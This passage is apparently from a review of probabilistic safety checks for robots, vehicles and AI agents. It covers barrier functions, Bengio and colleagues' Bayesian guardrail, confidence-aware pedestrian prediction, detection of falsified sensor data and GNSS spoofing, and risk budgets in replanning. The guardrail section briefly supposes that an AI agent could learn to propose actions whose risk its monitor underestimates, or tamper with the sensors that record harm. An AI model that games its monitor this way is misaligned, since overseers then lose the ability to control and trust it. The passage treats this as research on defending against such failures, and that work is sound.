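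The interval monitor's caution failed noticeably in only one benchmark, a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers hid some of the state variables from the learner. The proof did not apply there because the true model was not among the candidates. Even so, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for fewer sequences than the ordinary monitor did.

On a model with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate and the ordinary monitor took 1.8 milliseconds. Model size is a more serious limitation than speed. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the monitors' estimates were far from the exact risk, and on one with 21,520 states, the experiment did not finish within 12 hours.

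### Revising a barrier bound from observations

A system with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to list. Engineers can instead use a barrier function, a quantity calculated from the state. In one version, it is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If its current value is 0.1, the probability that the system will reach the unsafe region is at most 10%, because a higher probability would raise the expected future value above 0.1.

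Engineers usually calculate such a bound once, before launch. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, revise it whenever an observation places the system in a particular region at a particular time. They start from the definition of conditional probability:

P(harm | observations) = P(harm and observations) / P(observations)

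The method finds an upper bound U for the numerator and a lower bound L for the denominator. The probability of staying safe is then at least 1 − U/L. For example, if U is 6% and L is 30%, that probability is at least 80%.

To calculate U and L, the software works backwards from the latest observation to the launch. At each step it replaces the value of a state with the average value of the states that could follow, and it sets the value to zero for any state that contradicts an observation. The slowest part is finding a barrier function for the time after the latest observation, but engineers can do this in advance because it does not depend on what the system observes.

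Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine mathematical benchmarks. These three show how differently the guaranteed minimum probability of meeting the requirement can develop:

| Benchmark | No observations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka | 50.4% | 70.8% | 78.4% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| Osc | 43.6% | 53.2% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Descent | 70.4% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 50.2% | 12.4% |

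A system that accepted 70.4% as good enough to start the descent benchmark would have reason to reconsider by the fifth observation. But these figures are lower bounds, so a fall can mean either that the system has come closer to danger or that the bound has become looser. Looseness matters most when the observations are improbable. Overestimating U by two percentage points lowers the guaranteed safety by about 7 points when L is 30%, and by 40 points when L is 5%.

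The calculation before launch took 0.8 to 15 seconds. Updates with two observations took at most 0.05 seconds, but updates with five took 0.2 to 5.6 seconds, longer than the calculation before launch in two of the nine benchmarks. Because each update goes back to the launch, the method could become too slow on a long mission.

Feng and colleagues assume that the distribution of random disturbances is known, so their method can use observations to detect that a vehicle has drifted towards a rock, but not that the currents are stronger than the designers thought. Applied to the ramp, it would never revise p.

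### Barriers for a set of models

*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) deals with uncertainty about the model itself. It uses a barrier function that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A safety filter changes the controller's commands as little as possible while limiting how fast the barrier value falls as it approaches zero. How fast it falls depends on the system's dynamics, which are partly unknown, so the filter enforces the limit for every model in a credible set, which contains the true model with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%.

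Leung and Paré consider physical systems whose structure is known but whose stored energy has to be learned from noisy measurements. Uncertainty about the energy affects where the edge of the safe region lies, and uncertainty about the drift (how the system moves without control) affects how quickly the system approaches that edge. They use a separate credible set for each. If each set has a 5% chance of missing the truth, the chance that at least one misses is at most 10%, so the system stays safe at all future times with a posterior probability of at least 90%.

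When the drift set is an ellipsoid, a simple formula lets the filter check the whole set of models at once. The filter takes the expected rate of change of the barrier and subtracts a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, with 25 noisy measurements for learning, the unfiltered controller broke limits on both position and energy. The filter kept the mass well within the limits when each set was allowed a 5% chance of error, and let it come closer to them when 50% was allowed.

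Leung and Paré then repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh noise. Violations became more common as the allowed probability of error rose, and less common with more training data. The predicted and observed violation rates agreed better at lenient settings than at strict ones, although a designer would want to rely on the strict ones.

The proof also assumes that the filter can always find a permitted command. Too much caution can break this assumption, because a larger credible set requires a larger margin, and a real motor may not be strong enough to provide the correction.

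### Bounding harm across rival theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take the worst case over whole theories of the world instead of a few parameters. They propose a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's suggested actions if they are too likely to cause harm. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority could outvote that member. Always following the most pessimistic member would avoid this, but it would also give weight to far-fetched theories, so their bound on the probability of harm accounts for how well the evidence supports each theory.

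Pₜ(i) is the posterior probability of theory i after t observations, and hₜ(i, x) is the probability of harm that theory i gives in situation x, which includes the proposed action. The true theory is i\*, and its prior probability is P(i\*). Both theorems require P(i\*) to be above zero and the list of theories to be finite or countable, so that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theorems do not apply directly to the Beta prior on the ramp, because that prior is continuous and gives every exact value of p a probability of zero.

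The theorem for independent data assumes that all observations are independent draws from the same distribution and that no two theories describe the same distribution. At each time t, let j be a theory with the highest value of Pₜ(j) × hₜ(j, x). Then, with probability one, there is a time N such that for every t ≥ N

hₜ(i\*, x) ≤ hₜ(j, x)

The proof relies on the true theory having a higher posterior than any other once there is enough independent data. A different theory j can therefore match or exceed the true theory's product only if it predicts at least as much harm. The weakness is that nobody knows N, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular time, and a robot on its third crossing cannot tell whether N has passed.

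The theorem for general data allows observations to depend on one another and on the agent's own actions. The designer chooses a probability of failure δ and a cutoff α smaller than δ × P(i\*). The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for every time t and every situation x

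hₜ(i\*, x) ≤ the highest hₜ(i, x) among the theories kept

The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm under any theory it has kept is above a limit C.

This second guarantee does hold at all times at once. If the true theory generates the data, 1/Pₜ(i\*) does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a non-negative quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × P(i\*) is therefore also at most δ, however often the guardrail checks. But the theorem covers the accuracy of each harm estimate, not the total harm from all the actions the guardrail allows. If an agent took 25 actions, each with a 10% probability of harm, the probability of harm occurring at least once would be 93%.

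In the simple version of the ramp example, p is either 1%, with a prior of 90%, or 5%, with a prior of 10%. The designers do not know which is true, so to be covered in both cases with δ at 5%, they have to set α below 0.5%. The guardrail then keeps the 5% theory until its posterior falls below α, which takes 76 clean crossings. If the limit C is 3% per crossing, the guardrail rejects the first crossing, so the robot can never collect the evidence that would rule out the 5% theory. Averaging over the two theories would give a slip probability of 1.4% and allow the robot to cross.

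The guarantee does not apply if the true theory is missing from the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unreviewed online critique, argues that nobody can check this condition independently, since showing that the list contains an adequate model of the world comes close to solving the original safety problem. This objection is strong for an agent in open-ended settings but weaker for the ramp, where engineers can at least test whether a constant slip probability fits the data. Bengio and colleagues state the condition explicitly and describe removing it as an open problem.

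A related difficulty is that the system learns about harm through sensors. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and a rival when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If the sensors fail, the data will favour the rival. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the sensors is harm under the true theory, the guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper with them.

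### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, each described by ten binary features. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features bring reward, and each payout also includes random noise. A payout above a set threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so pursuing reward leads the agent towards danger. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 steps. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the software can calculate the posterior exactly.

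The researchers compared guardrails based on the two theorems with one that averages over the posterior and one that uses the true theory. They ran 10,000 games for each, with several values of the limit C. If a guardrail rejected every option, the game ended.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory known | Almost no explosions when C was small enough, many at C = 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at small C, frequent ones at larger C, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
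| General-data rule, α near 0 | Rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward |
| General-data rule, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse |
| General-data rule, α near 1 | Rejected little, so explosions were frequent |
| Independent-data rule | About as cautious as the general-data rule with low α |

The worst-case rule did not clearly beat averaging at any setting. Its advantage is its guarantee, which here requires a very small α. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so limiting the probability of failure to 5% requires an α below about 0.00005. For any α above 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee. The independent-data rule had no guarantee in this game, because the agent's choices depend on what it has learned.

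In a separate test with randomly chosen actions, the general-data rule overestimated the true risk more often than the theorem requires, particularly at large α. However, most of the overestimates were for fairly harmless actions. When an action had a true harm probability of 50%, the rule with a large α usually underestimated it. A monitor can therefore be cautious on average and still underestimate the risk of dangerous actions.

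### The cost of computing and of caution

Outside such a game, nobody can list every theory and calculate its posterior. In a foreword to *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), a blog post about the paper, a co-author agrees that the hard part is probably obtaining the Bayesian oracle, the system that supplies these posteriors. They describe the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

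Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the posterior quickly at run time. But the theorems assume exact posteriors, and a network will make mistakes. The agent might even learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Finding the set of theories to keep is also much harder than approximating the posterior. Another bound avoids this step and needs less computation. It divides the highest value of Pₜ(i) × hₜ(i, x) by δ × P(i\*). If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, this multiplies the highest value by 2,000, so the bound will often exceed 100% and be useless.

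Even with perfect computation, some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, providing evidence that the agent can't gather itself because of the guardrail. They have no bound on how many useful actions their rule would block.

A fixed limit such as C also ignores the risk of doing nothing. In the game, stopping only forfeits reward, but where stopping is dangerous, a fixed limit could reject every option. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail for an AI system that answers questions. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold amount or more, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of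 no harm. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% increases them by 0.70, while one that raises it from 10% to 10.1% increases them by only 0.01. A high background risk therefore does not block every answer, but the guardrail needs a reliable estimate of the probability of harm when the system gives no answer.

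## When every available model is wrong or the sensor data are false

At least one of the software's models has to describe the world well, whether the software averages the risk over its models or takes the worst case among them. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model correctly specified if some value of its parameters would generate the data the way the world does. Otherwise the model is misspecified, which Jewson considers the usual situation in practice. More data generally do not fix a misspecified model, although they do reduce the influence of a poor prior.

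### Confidence in the least bad model

Suppose the true slip probability is 2% in the version of the ramp example where the designers allow only two values, 1% with a prior of 90% and 5% with a prior of 10%. The mission has 20 crossings, any slip counts as harm, and the risk limit is 20%. The true mission risk is 33.2%, so the robot should not start. The table gives the averaged risk if the robot slips on exactly 2% of its test crossings.

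| Test crossings | Slips | Posterior probability that p is 5% | Averaged mission risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 4.7% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.003% | 18.2% |

With no data, the check correctly keeps the robot from starting. After 300 test crossings, it lets the robot start. After 1,000, the software assigns almost all of its probability to a risk that is little more than half the true one.

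Each slip divides the odds of a 1% slip rate against a 5% rate by five, while each clean crossing multiplies them by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042. Fifty crossings with one slip multiply the odds by about 1.5, so the software assigns steadily more probability to 1%, the wrong value.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution g. This divergence is the average of log(g/p) over data from g, where p is the candidate's probability for the same data. Here it is 0.0039 for the 1% model and 0.0121 for the 5% model, so the 1% model wins. But the divergence measures how well a model predicts everything the robot logs, which is mostly uneventful crossings, so the model with the smallest divergence can still be badly wrong about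 the risk.

With a continuous prior such as the Beta, the estimate would converge on the 2%. Such a prior would not help if the model's structure were wrong, for instance if a slip left water on the robot's foot and made another slip more likely. The posterior for p would still become narrow, and its 95% interval might contain the best-fitting value much less than 95% of the time. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the true coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

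Statisticians often counter this overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate. With w at 0.5, each slip or clean crossing on the ramp adds only half a count to the stored numbers. This widens the posterior but does not change the value it converges to. In the example with two candidates, the robot would reach the same mistaken certainty after twice as many crossings.

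Bayes' rule only compares the candidate models with each other. Checking them against the data is a separate step, which would expose the problem here, because a robot with a 1% slip probability has only about a 0.3% chance of slipping 20 or more times in 1,000 crossings. But a good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that one can establish that a model is misspecified but can never be sure that it is well specified.

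### Adjusting confidence in a predicted walk

Some systems compare predictions with observations at every step and use the result to decide how far to rely on the model. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this for a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person. The quadcopter's model assumes that she is taking the shortest route to a known goal g. Each movement u that she could make from her position x gets a score:

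Q(x, u) = −(length of u) − (distance from x + u to g)

The probability of that movement is then

P(u | x, β) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / Σ e^(βQ(x, u′))

where the sum covers all the movements u′ open to her. If β is zero, all movements are equally likely. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the most direct one.

Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model. If someone walks around a coffee spill that the robot does not know about, the person is behaving sensibly and the robot's prediction is wrong.

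The robot keeps a belief b(β) over about ten values of β and updates it with Bayes' rule after each movement:

new b(β) = P(u | x, β) × b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) × b(β′)

Between updates it moves the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities, so that older movements count for less.

In a simplified example, the goal is 5 m ahead and the person can step 1 m forward, left, right or back. The robot initially assigns equal probability to three values of β, and the person then steps left.

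| β | Forward | Left (same for right) | Back | Belief after the step to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.3% | 24.9% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 18.5% | 7.5% | 42.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.002% | almost 0 | 0.004% |

One sideways step practically rules out the highest confidence level. The probability that her next step is forward, averaged over the belief, falls from 61% to about 39%, and the predicted positions spread out.

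Repeating this calculation for later steps gives the probability that she will be at each place at each future moment. For every point on a possible flight path, the planner adds up the probability of all the positions where she and the quadcopter could collide, allowing for the quadcopter's largest possible deviation from its path. It rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%. The limit applies to each moment separately, not to the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They rely on constant replanning to correct underestimates of the risk before a collision.

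They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the person walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three versions performed about equally well. When the person had to avoid a spill missing from the robot's map, updating β kept the quadcopter further away than either fixed value did, and the quadcopter also arrived sooner. When the person walked to a goal that was not in the robot's model, the distances were similar but updating β saved several seconds.

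Surprisingly, the planner with a fixed low confidence did not keep the greatest distance from the spill-avoiding walkers, even though its predictions were wide. One possible reason is that a wider prediction assigns less probability to each spot. The collision zone is a square 30 cm wide in a room 3.66 m wide, so it covers 0.7% of the floor before the planner adds its margin for deviations. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere, every spot in the room would pass a 1% risk limit without that margin. Wide predictions therefore make the planner cautious only if the risk limit is low enough for the size of the area.

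### Faster predictions and road traffic

Earlier versions of the method calculated probabilities for every possible position of the person, which limited them to slow robots and one or two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025) instead simulate 8,192 walkers in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. For each walker, the software draws a value of β and a goal from its current belief, then draws movements from the formula above. A graphics processor (GPU) moves all the walkers at once, and the places they reach give the predicted probabilities. Because the belief covers β and the goal jointly, an unexpected turn can also count as evidence for a different goal.

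Lu and colleagues timed predictions for one person:

| Hardware and code | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 0.130 s | 2.493 s |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 s | 0.229 s |
| GPU, not compiled | 2.826 s | 3.253 s |
| GPU, compiled | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

The fastest version makes about 125 predictions a second. Lu and colleagues emphasise that it is 300 times as fast as plain Python, but it is only about 29 times as fast as compiled code on an ordinary processor. The GPU brought no benefit without compilation.

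A wheeled robot moved among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m, making 11 predictions a second for all five. In another test with two people, it made 45 predictions a second and reached 1.1 m/s. Its planner heavily penalised positions with a collision probability of 10% or more, a much looser limit than the 1% used by Fisac and colleagues. Even so, the predictions for several people at first filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers removed fast movements from the predictions for anyone standing still.

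They also saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. The experiments show that the method can run in real time with several people, but do not test whether faster predictions prevent collisions.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) also applies β to a neural network that predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve. It divides the curve's variance by β, which widens the curve when confidence is low. In one scenario, a driver makes an unexpected U-turn. With the updates, the automated car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops in time, whereas without them it crashes.

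Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, simulated a car cutting in on a motorway. About 2.6 seconds before a crash, the estimated collision probability was close to 20% with confidence updating and 10% without. In a similar event without a crash, the estimate peaked at 3% with updating and 16% without. In both events the belief settled on the narrowest spread available, so the improvement came from correcting a predictor whose predictions had been too uncertain. These results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when predictions are confident but wrong.

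### What the confidence parameter cannot detect

The robot gets evidence for a lower β only after someone has moved unexpectedly. If a person follows the predicted route for ten steps and then turns towards the robot, those ten steps give no warning, and they make the prediction narrower just before it fails.

Even at β = 0, the model spreads probability only over the movements it contains. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the person either walks at about 1 m/s or stands still, so someone running at 3 m/s would soon be beyond every predicted position. The model also assumes that the person does not react to the robot, but people often did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. A low β does not identify which assumption failed, so the robot cannot use it to decide whether to look for a new goal, an obstacle or a faster person.

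The update also treats the measured positions as correct. Fisac and colleagues recorded their walks with a motion-capture system, which is far more accurate than most robots' sensors. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) reports that developers train and evaluate human motion predictors on such recordings, and that nobody has tested how the predictors behave when cameras only estimate the person's pose. A pose estimator's own noise estimate is not enough because it does not capture unfamiliar inputs, so some systems add a separate detector for them.

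Another approach, conformal prediction, measures prediction errors on recordings set aside for the purpose and makes the predicted region large enough to cover nearly all of them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses it to predict where people near a robot may be. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than under the ISO 13855 safety standard, which extends the region at a constant speed. The simulated tasks produced four critical failures, which gave an estimated 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction requires new situations to resemble the recorded ones, so this method, too, can fail when people behave in ways that the recordings do not include.

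### Testing the gap between prediction and reading

Filters can become overconfident in a similar way. In a basic Kalman filter, the variance depends on the number of measurements and their assumed precision, but not on their values. In the earlier example of a vehicle's drag, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.03 whether the reading implies a drag of 1.3 or 13. The variance can therefore keep shrinking while the readings are far from the filter's estimate, and as it shrinks, the filter gives each new reading less weight.

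A residual test guards against this. The residual, or innovation, is the difference between the actual reading and the filter's prediction. The software squares it and divides by the variance it should have, which is the estimate's variance plus the measurement's. With a drag estimate of 1.0 and a reading of 1.3, this gives

0.3² / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.56

A reading of 13 would give 900. An alarm threshold of 9 corresponds to a residual of three standard deviations. If the model and variances are right, chance alone produces a larger residual about 0.3% of the time. For several sensors, the residual z is a list of numbers with covariance matrix Σ, and the formula becomes zᵀΣ⁻¹z. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a version that sums the results over a window of recent readings, so several moderate residuals can also trigger an alarm.

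After an alarm, the system can discard the reading or increase the filter's variance so that new readings count for more. It should discard the reading if the sensor is faulty, but if the model is wrong, it needs the reading to correct the estimate. The size of the residual does not show whether the sensor or the model is at fault. In a satellite navigation test described in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), residuals grew both when signals were false and when genuine signals were weak or reflected off surroundings. Until the cause is clear, the safety check can at least stop relying on the filter's stated precision.

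Engineers also have to choose the threshold. In the experiments of *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), a higher threshold reduced false alarms, but the detector missed many more attacks. Large falsifications are easier to catch. *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) simulates agents tracking a target together when two of them suddenly receive strongly falsified data. A residual threshold identified and isolated those two agents, which led to smaller tracking errors than in a group without detection.

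### Small errors in the same direction

Residual tests are much worse at detecting small errors that persist. Suppose the vehicle's true drag is 1.0 and the filter starts with that estimate, but every reading is too high by 0.3 because of a fault or deliberate falsification. The table leaves out random noise.

| Readings so far | Estimated drag | Filter's standard deviation | Next residual, in standard deviations |
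|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 27 | 1.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The residual stays far below three standard deviations and shrinks as the estimate gets worse. After 27 readings, the estimate is more than four of the filter's standard deviations from the truth. The test compares each reading with a prediction the filter makes from earlier readings, so once the error is in the prediction, the reading and the prediction agree. *Cubature Kalman Filter as a Robust State Estimator Against Model Uncertainty* (2025) likewise notes that the chi-squared test, the standard residual test, can miss injected false data.

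An independent sensor makes the error detectable by comparison. If it also takes 27 readings with the same noise but without the error, the two averages should differ by about 0.3. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.09, so the gap is more than three standard deviations. The software has to compare the two sensors before it merges their data, because a filter that averages them would produce a wrong estimate about halfway between the two and report low uncertainty.

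### A false clock at Jammertest

Field data on falsified signals are scarce because it is illegal to transmit interference on satellite-navigation frequencies. Jammertest, an event at Bleik in Norway, is an exception. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes it as the largest field test of its kind.

*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) analyses a recording from the 2024 event. Satellite receivers provide time as well as position, and power grids and mobile networks depend on that time. False signals moved the receiver's clock by about 1.01 milliseconds while the receiver reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, so the actual error was roughly 20,000 times the reported one. The false signals moved the time from all the satellites together, so the receiver's position hardly changed and its calculations remained consistent.

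Baweja compared two tests for detecting the error. The first used the receiver's own clock as its reference. The false signals had been steering that clock all along, so the test raised an alarm only when the error had reached about 993 microseconds, almost its full size. The second test compared the clock values from different satellites, which normally agree to about 22 nanoseconds, and its alarm threshold was 110 nanoseconds. It raised an alarm about 17 minutes into the recording, some four minutes before the false signals had taken over completely. When this alarm was raised, the clock error was between 0.3 and 3.7 microseconds, depending on the reference used to calculate it.

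After an alarm, the receiver can stop following the satellites and rely on its own oscillator. Baweja calculates an error budget of 114 nanoseconds for one second on the oscillator and 458 nanoseconds for one minute. These figures apply only if the comparison between satellites has detected the problem. If the receiver has only the self-referential test, its error cannot be limited in this way, because a slow enough drift never triggers the test.

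These figures come from one recorded attack and a preprint by a single author at a company. Baweja reconstructed the clock error from the raw satellite data, without an independent clock to confirm it, and has not validated the budget in the field. The comparison between satellites worked only because the false signals were slightly inconsistent with each other, so better coordinated signals might have passed it.

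Sensors that do not use satellites avoid that weakness. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) compares a phone's satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks and with data from its motion sensors. In an evaluation that included phone data from Jammertest, this method detected up to three times as many attacks as the alternatives tested, at a low false-alarm rate. It assumes that the other sources are genuine. A second sensor protects a safety judgement only if it measures the quantity that the judgement depends on. This method excludes attacks that change only the time, so it would not cover the case that Baweja analysed.

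### Limiting the influence of one reading

Engineers can also limit how far any single reading moves the estimate. When errors are assumed to follow the usual bell curve, the penalty for a mismatch grows with its square, so one extreme reading can outweigh many ordinary ones. Jewson reviews alternatives that reduce the influence of extreme readings, such as distributions with heavier tails and loss functions that grow more slowly for large errors.

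In the drag example, a single false reading of 5.0 would move the ordinary estimate from 1.0 to 2.0. If the software caps the residual at three standard deviations, or 1.2, the estimate moves only to 1.3, however extreme the reading is. But the constant error of 0.3 is well below the cap, so the cap does not reduce its effect. The cap limits the effect of a large false reading until other sensors can expose it, but detecting a small persistent error still requires an independent comparison.

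Jewson notes that many of these methods lose some statistical efficiency when the model is correct. A further drawback for safety judgements is that the readings that fit the model worst may be genuine signs of danger. A slip on the ramp is an outlier among clean crossings but also the most informative event in the log. A robot that gives such readings less weight in its estimate therefore still needs to treat them as a reason to slow down or look again.

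## How repeated checks can add up to more risk than was allowed

A mission's total risk can reach several times the risk limit if the system keeps replacing its plan and allows each new plan the full limit. This can happen even if every risk estimate is correct and every plan passes its safety check.

Repeated checks cannot raise the mission's risk if they can only stop the plan and stopping is safe. Each check either leaves the plan unchanged or stops it, which prevents any harm that lay ahead. If stopping carries its own risk, a stop helps only when the remaining risk of continuing is higher, so frequent false alarms could make the mission more dangerous.

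A check that can approve a new plan is different, because the new plan may contain risks that the old one did not. The chain-cleaning underwater vehicle has this type of check, and it applies its 5% limit afresh at every cleaning attempt.

### Limits per step and limits per mission

Many planners limit the probability of harm at each moment but not over the whole mission. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter worked this way, and so does a more recent planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), which applies a constant collision limit to every time step. A limit of 1% at each of 20 steps allows a mission risk of up to 20%.

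The 20% comes from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no higher than the sum of their probabilities. Engineers can also use it to keep a mission-wide limit, by dividing that limit by the number of steps. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) points out how strict the per-step limit becomes in long missions. A mission limit of 5% leaves 0.25% per step over 20 steps and 0.005% per step over 1,000.

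This is often stricter than necessary, because the sum is exact only if no two of the events can happen in the same mission. *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for replanning a rocket's ascent after an engine fault. The rocket's computer cannot measure the remaining thrust exactly in the time available, so the same error affects the rest of the flight. If that error caused every violation, 20 steps with a 1% risk each could have a joint risk of only 1%. The method accounts for this correlation when calculating how far the rocket may stray, but it sets a separate risk limit for each constraint, such as heating or air pressure, and no limit for the flight as a whole.

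Dividing the limit equally among the steps also wastes some of it, because risk is uneven. A truck, for example, faces most of its risk at junctions and almost none in an empty yard. Some planners set one limit for the whole plan and let the software distribute the risk over the steps. This works if the system carries out the plan to the end, but most systems replan long before that.

### How a renewed limit adds up

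*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem using a car on a racetrack with two sharp curves. Neither curve is dangerous at 70 mph. Taking the first at 100 mph carries a 10% chance of crashing, and so does taking the second at 90 mph. The car should go as fast as possible while keeping the probability of a crash at or below 10%.

At the start, the best plan is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70. This plan has a crash risk of exactly 10%. If the car gets through the first curve, it plans again with a new 10% limit and can now take the second curve at 90. The total probability of a crash is then 10% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%, although each plan met the limit when the car adopted it.

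The general case works the same way. Let T be the number of steps in the task and α the limit for all of them. Planning the whole task at once takes too much computation, so the planner looks only N steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. An even spread of the risk would give α/T to each step, so it seems reasonable to allow each plan

N × α/T = αN/T

But nothing prevents the planner from putting all of this into the first step and scheduling careful driving for the rest. The next plan then replaces the careful steps before the vehicle reaches them. If this happens every time, the T steps that the vehicle actually takes have a total risk of

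T × αN/T = αN

With α at 5%, N at 10 and T at 20, each plan may have a risk of 2.5%, and the total comes to 50%. This sum is again an upper bound, by Boole's inequality. If harm ends the task, the vehicle has to survive each step to reach the next, so the mission risk is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, which is still eight times the limit.

Such a result occurs only when taking risks early is beneficial at every step. A vehicle that meets one dangerous junction in an otherwise low-risk task would accumulate far less risk.

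### Spending from a budget

Huang and colleagues propose that the planner keep a running budget, ρ, which starts at ρ₀ and grows by δ at each step. To limit the risk over a whole task, an operator sets δ to zero. To limit the risk per hour, the operator sets ρ₀ to zero and chooses δ to match that limit.

At each step, the planner looks for the plan that best meets its objective among those whose estimated risk fits the budget. After choosing one, it subtracts from the budget the risk of the plan's first step and the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterwards. It includes the stop because the vehicle will brake if the next round of planning finds no plan that fits.

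On the racetrack, the budget starts at 10%. Taking the first curve at 100 mph uses all of it, so the car must take the second at 70 mph, and the total risk stays at 10%. In general, the planner can never subtract more than the budget has received, so by Boole's inequality the probability of a collision over T steps is at most ρ₀ + δT.

The guarantee depends only on the estimates for the next step and the stop after it. The software makes these estimates cautiously, by assuming that no further observations will arrive. It can use more optimistic forecasts for later steps, since it will plan them again.

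In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to get past another that was turning left. The risk limit was 1%, and each planner made 1,000 runs.

| Planner | Collisions | Cost of the journey |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Renewed limit, cautious forecasts | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Renewed limit, optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The budget planner used all the risk it was allowed and had a lower cost than the two cautious planners. The evidence that the optimistic planner broke the limit is weak, because its 1.5% result has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The cautious planner with a renewed limit stayed far below 1%, so the build-up of risk that motivated the budget did not appear. Huang and colleagues explain that this was because the scenario contained only one risky event.

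In the second test, with three vehicles and a limit of one in a million, the budget planner had a 9.6% lower cost than the cautious planner with a renewed limit. No planner had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is too few runs to test the limit, since a planner with a thousand times the allowed risk would probably have had at most one collision.

Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real truck in a trailer yard, with the other vehicles simulated for safety. The truck stayed within its risk budget. This shows that the software can track the budget in real time, but the risks it subtracts are estimates from its own model. If the model underestimates them, the truck can exceed the budget while the planner still shows some remaining.

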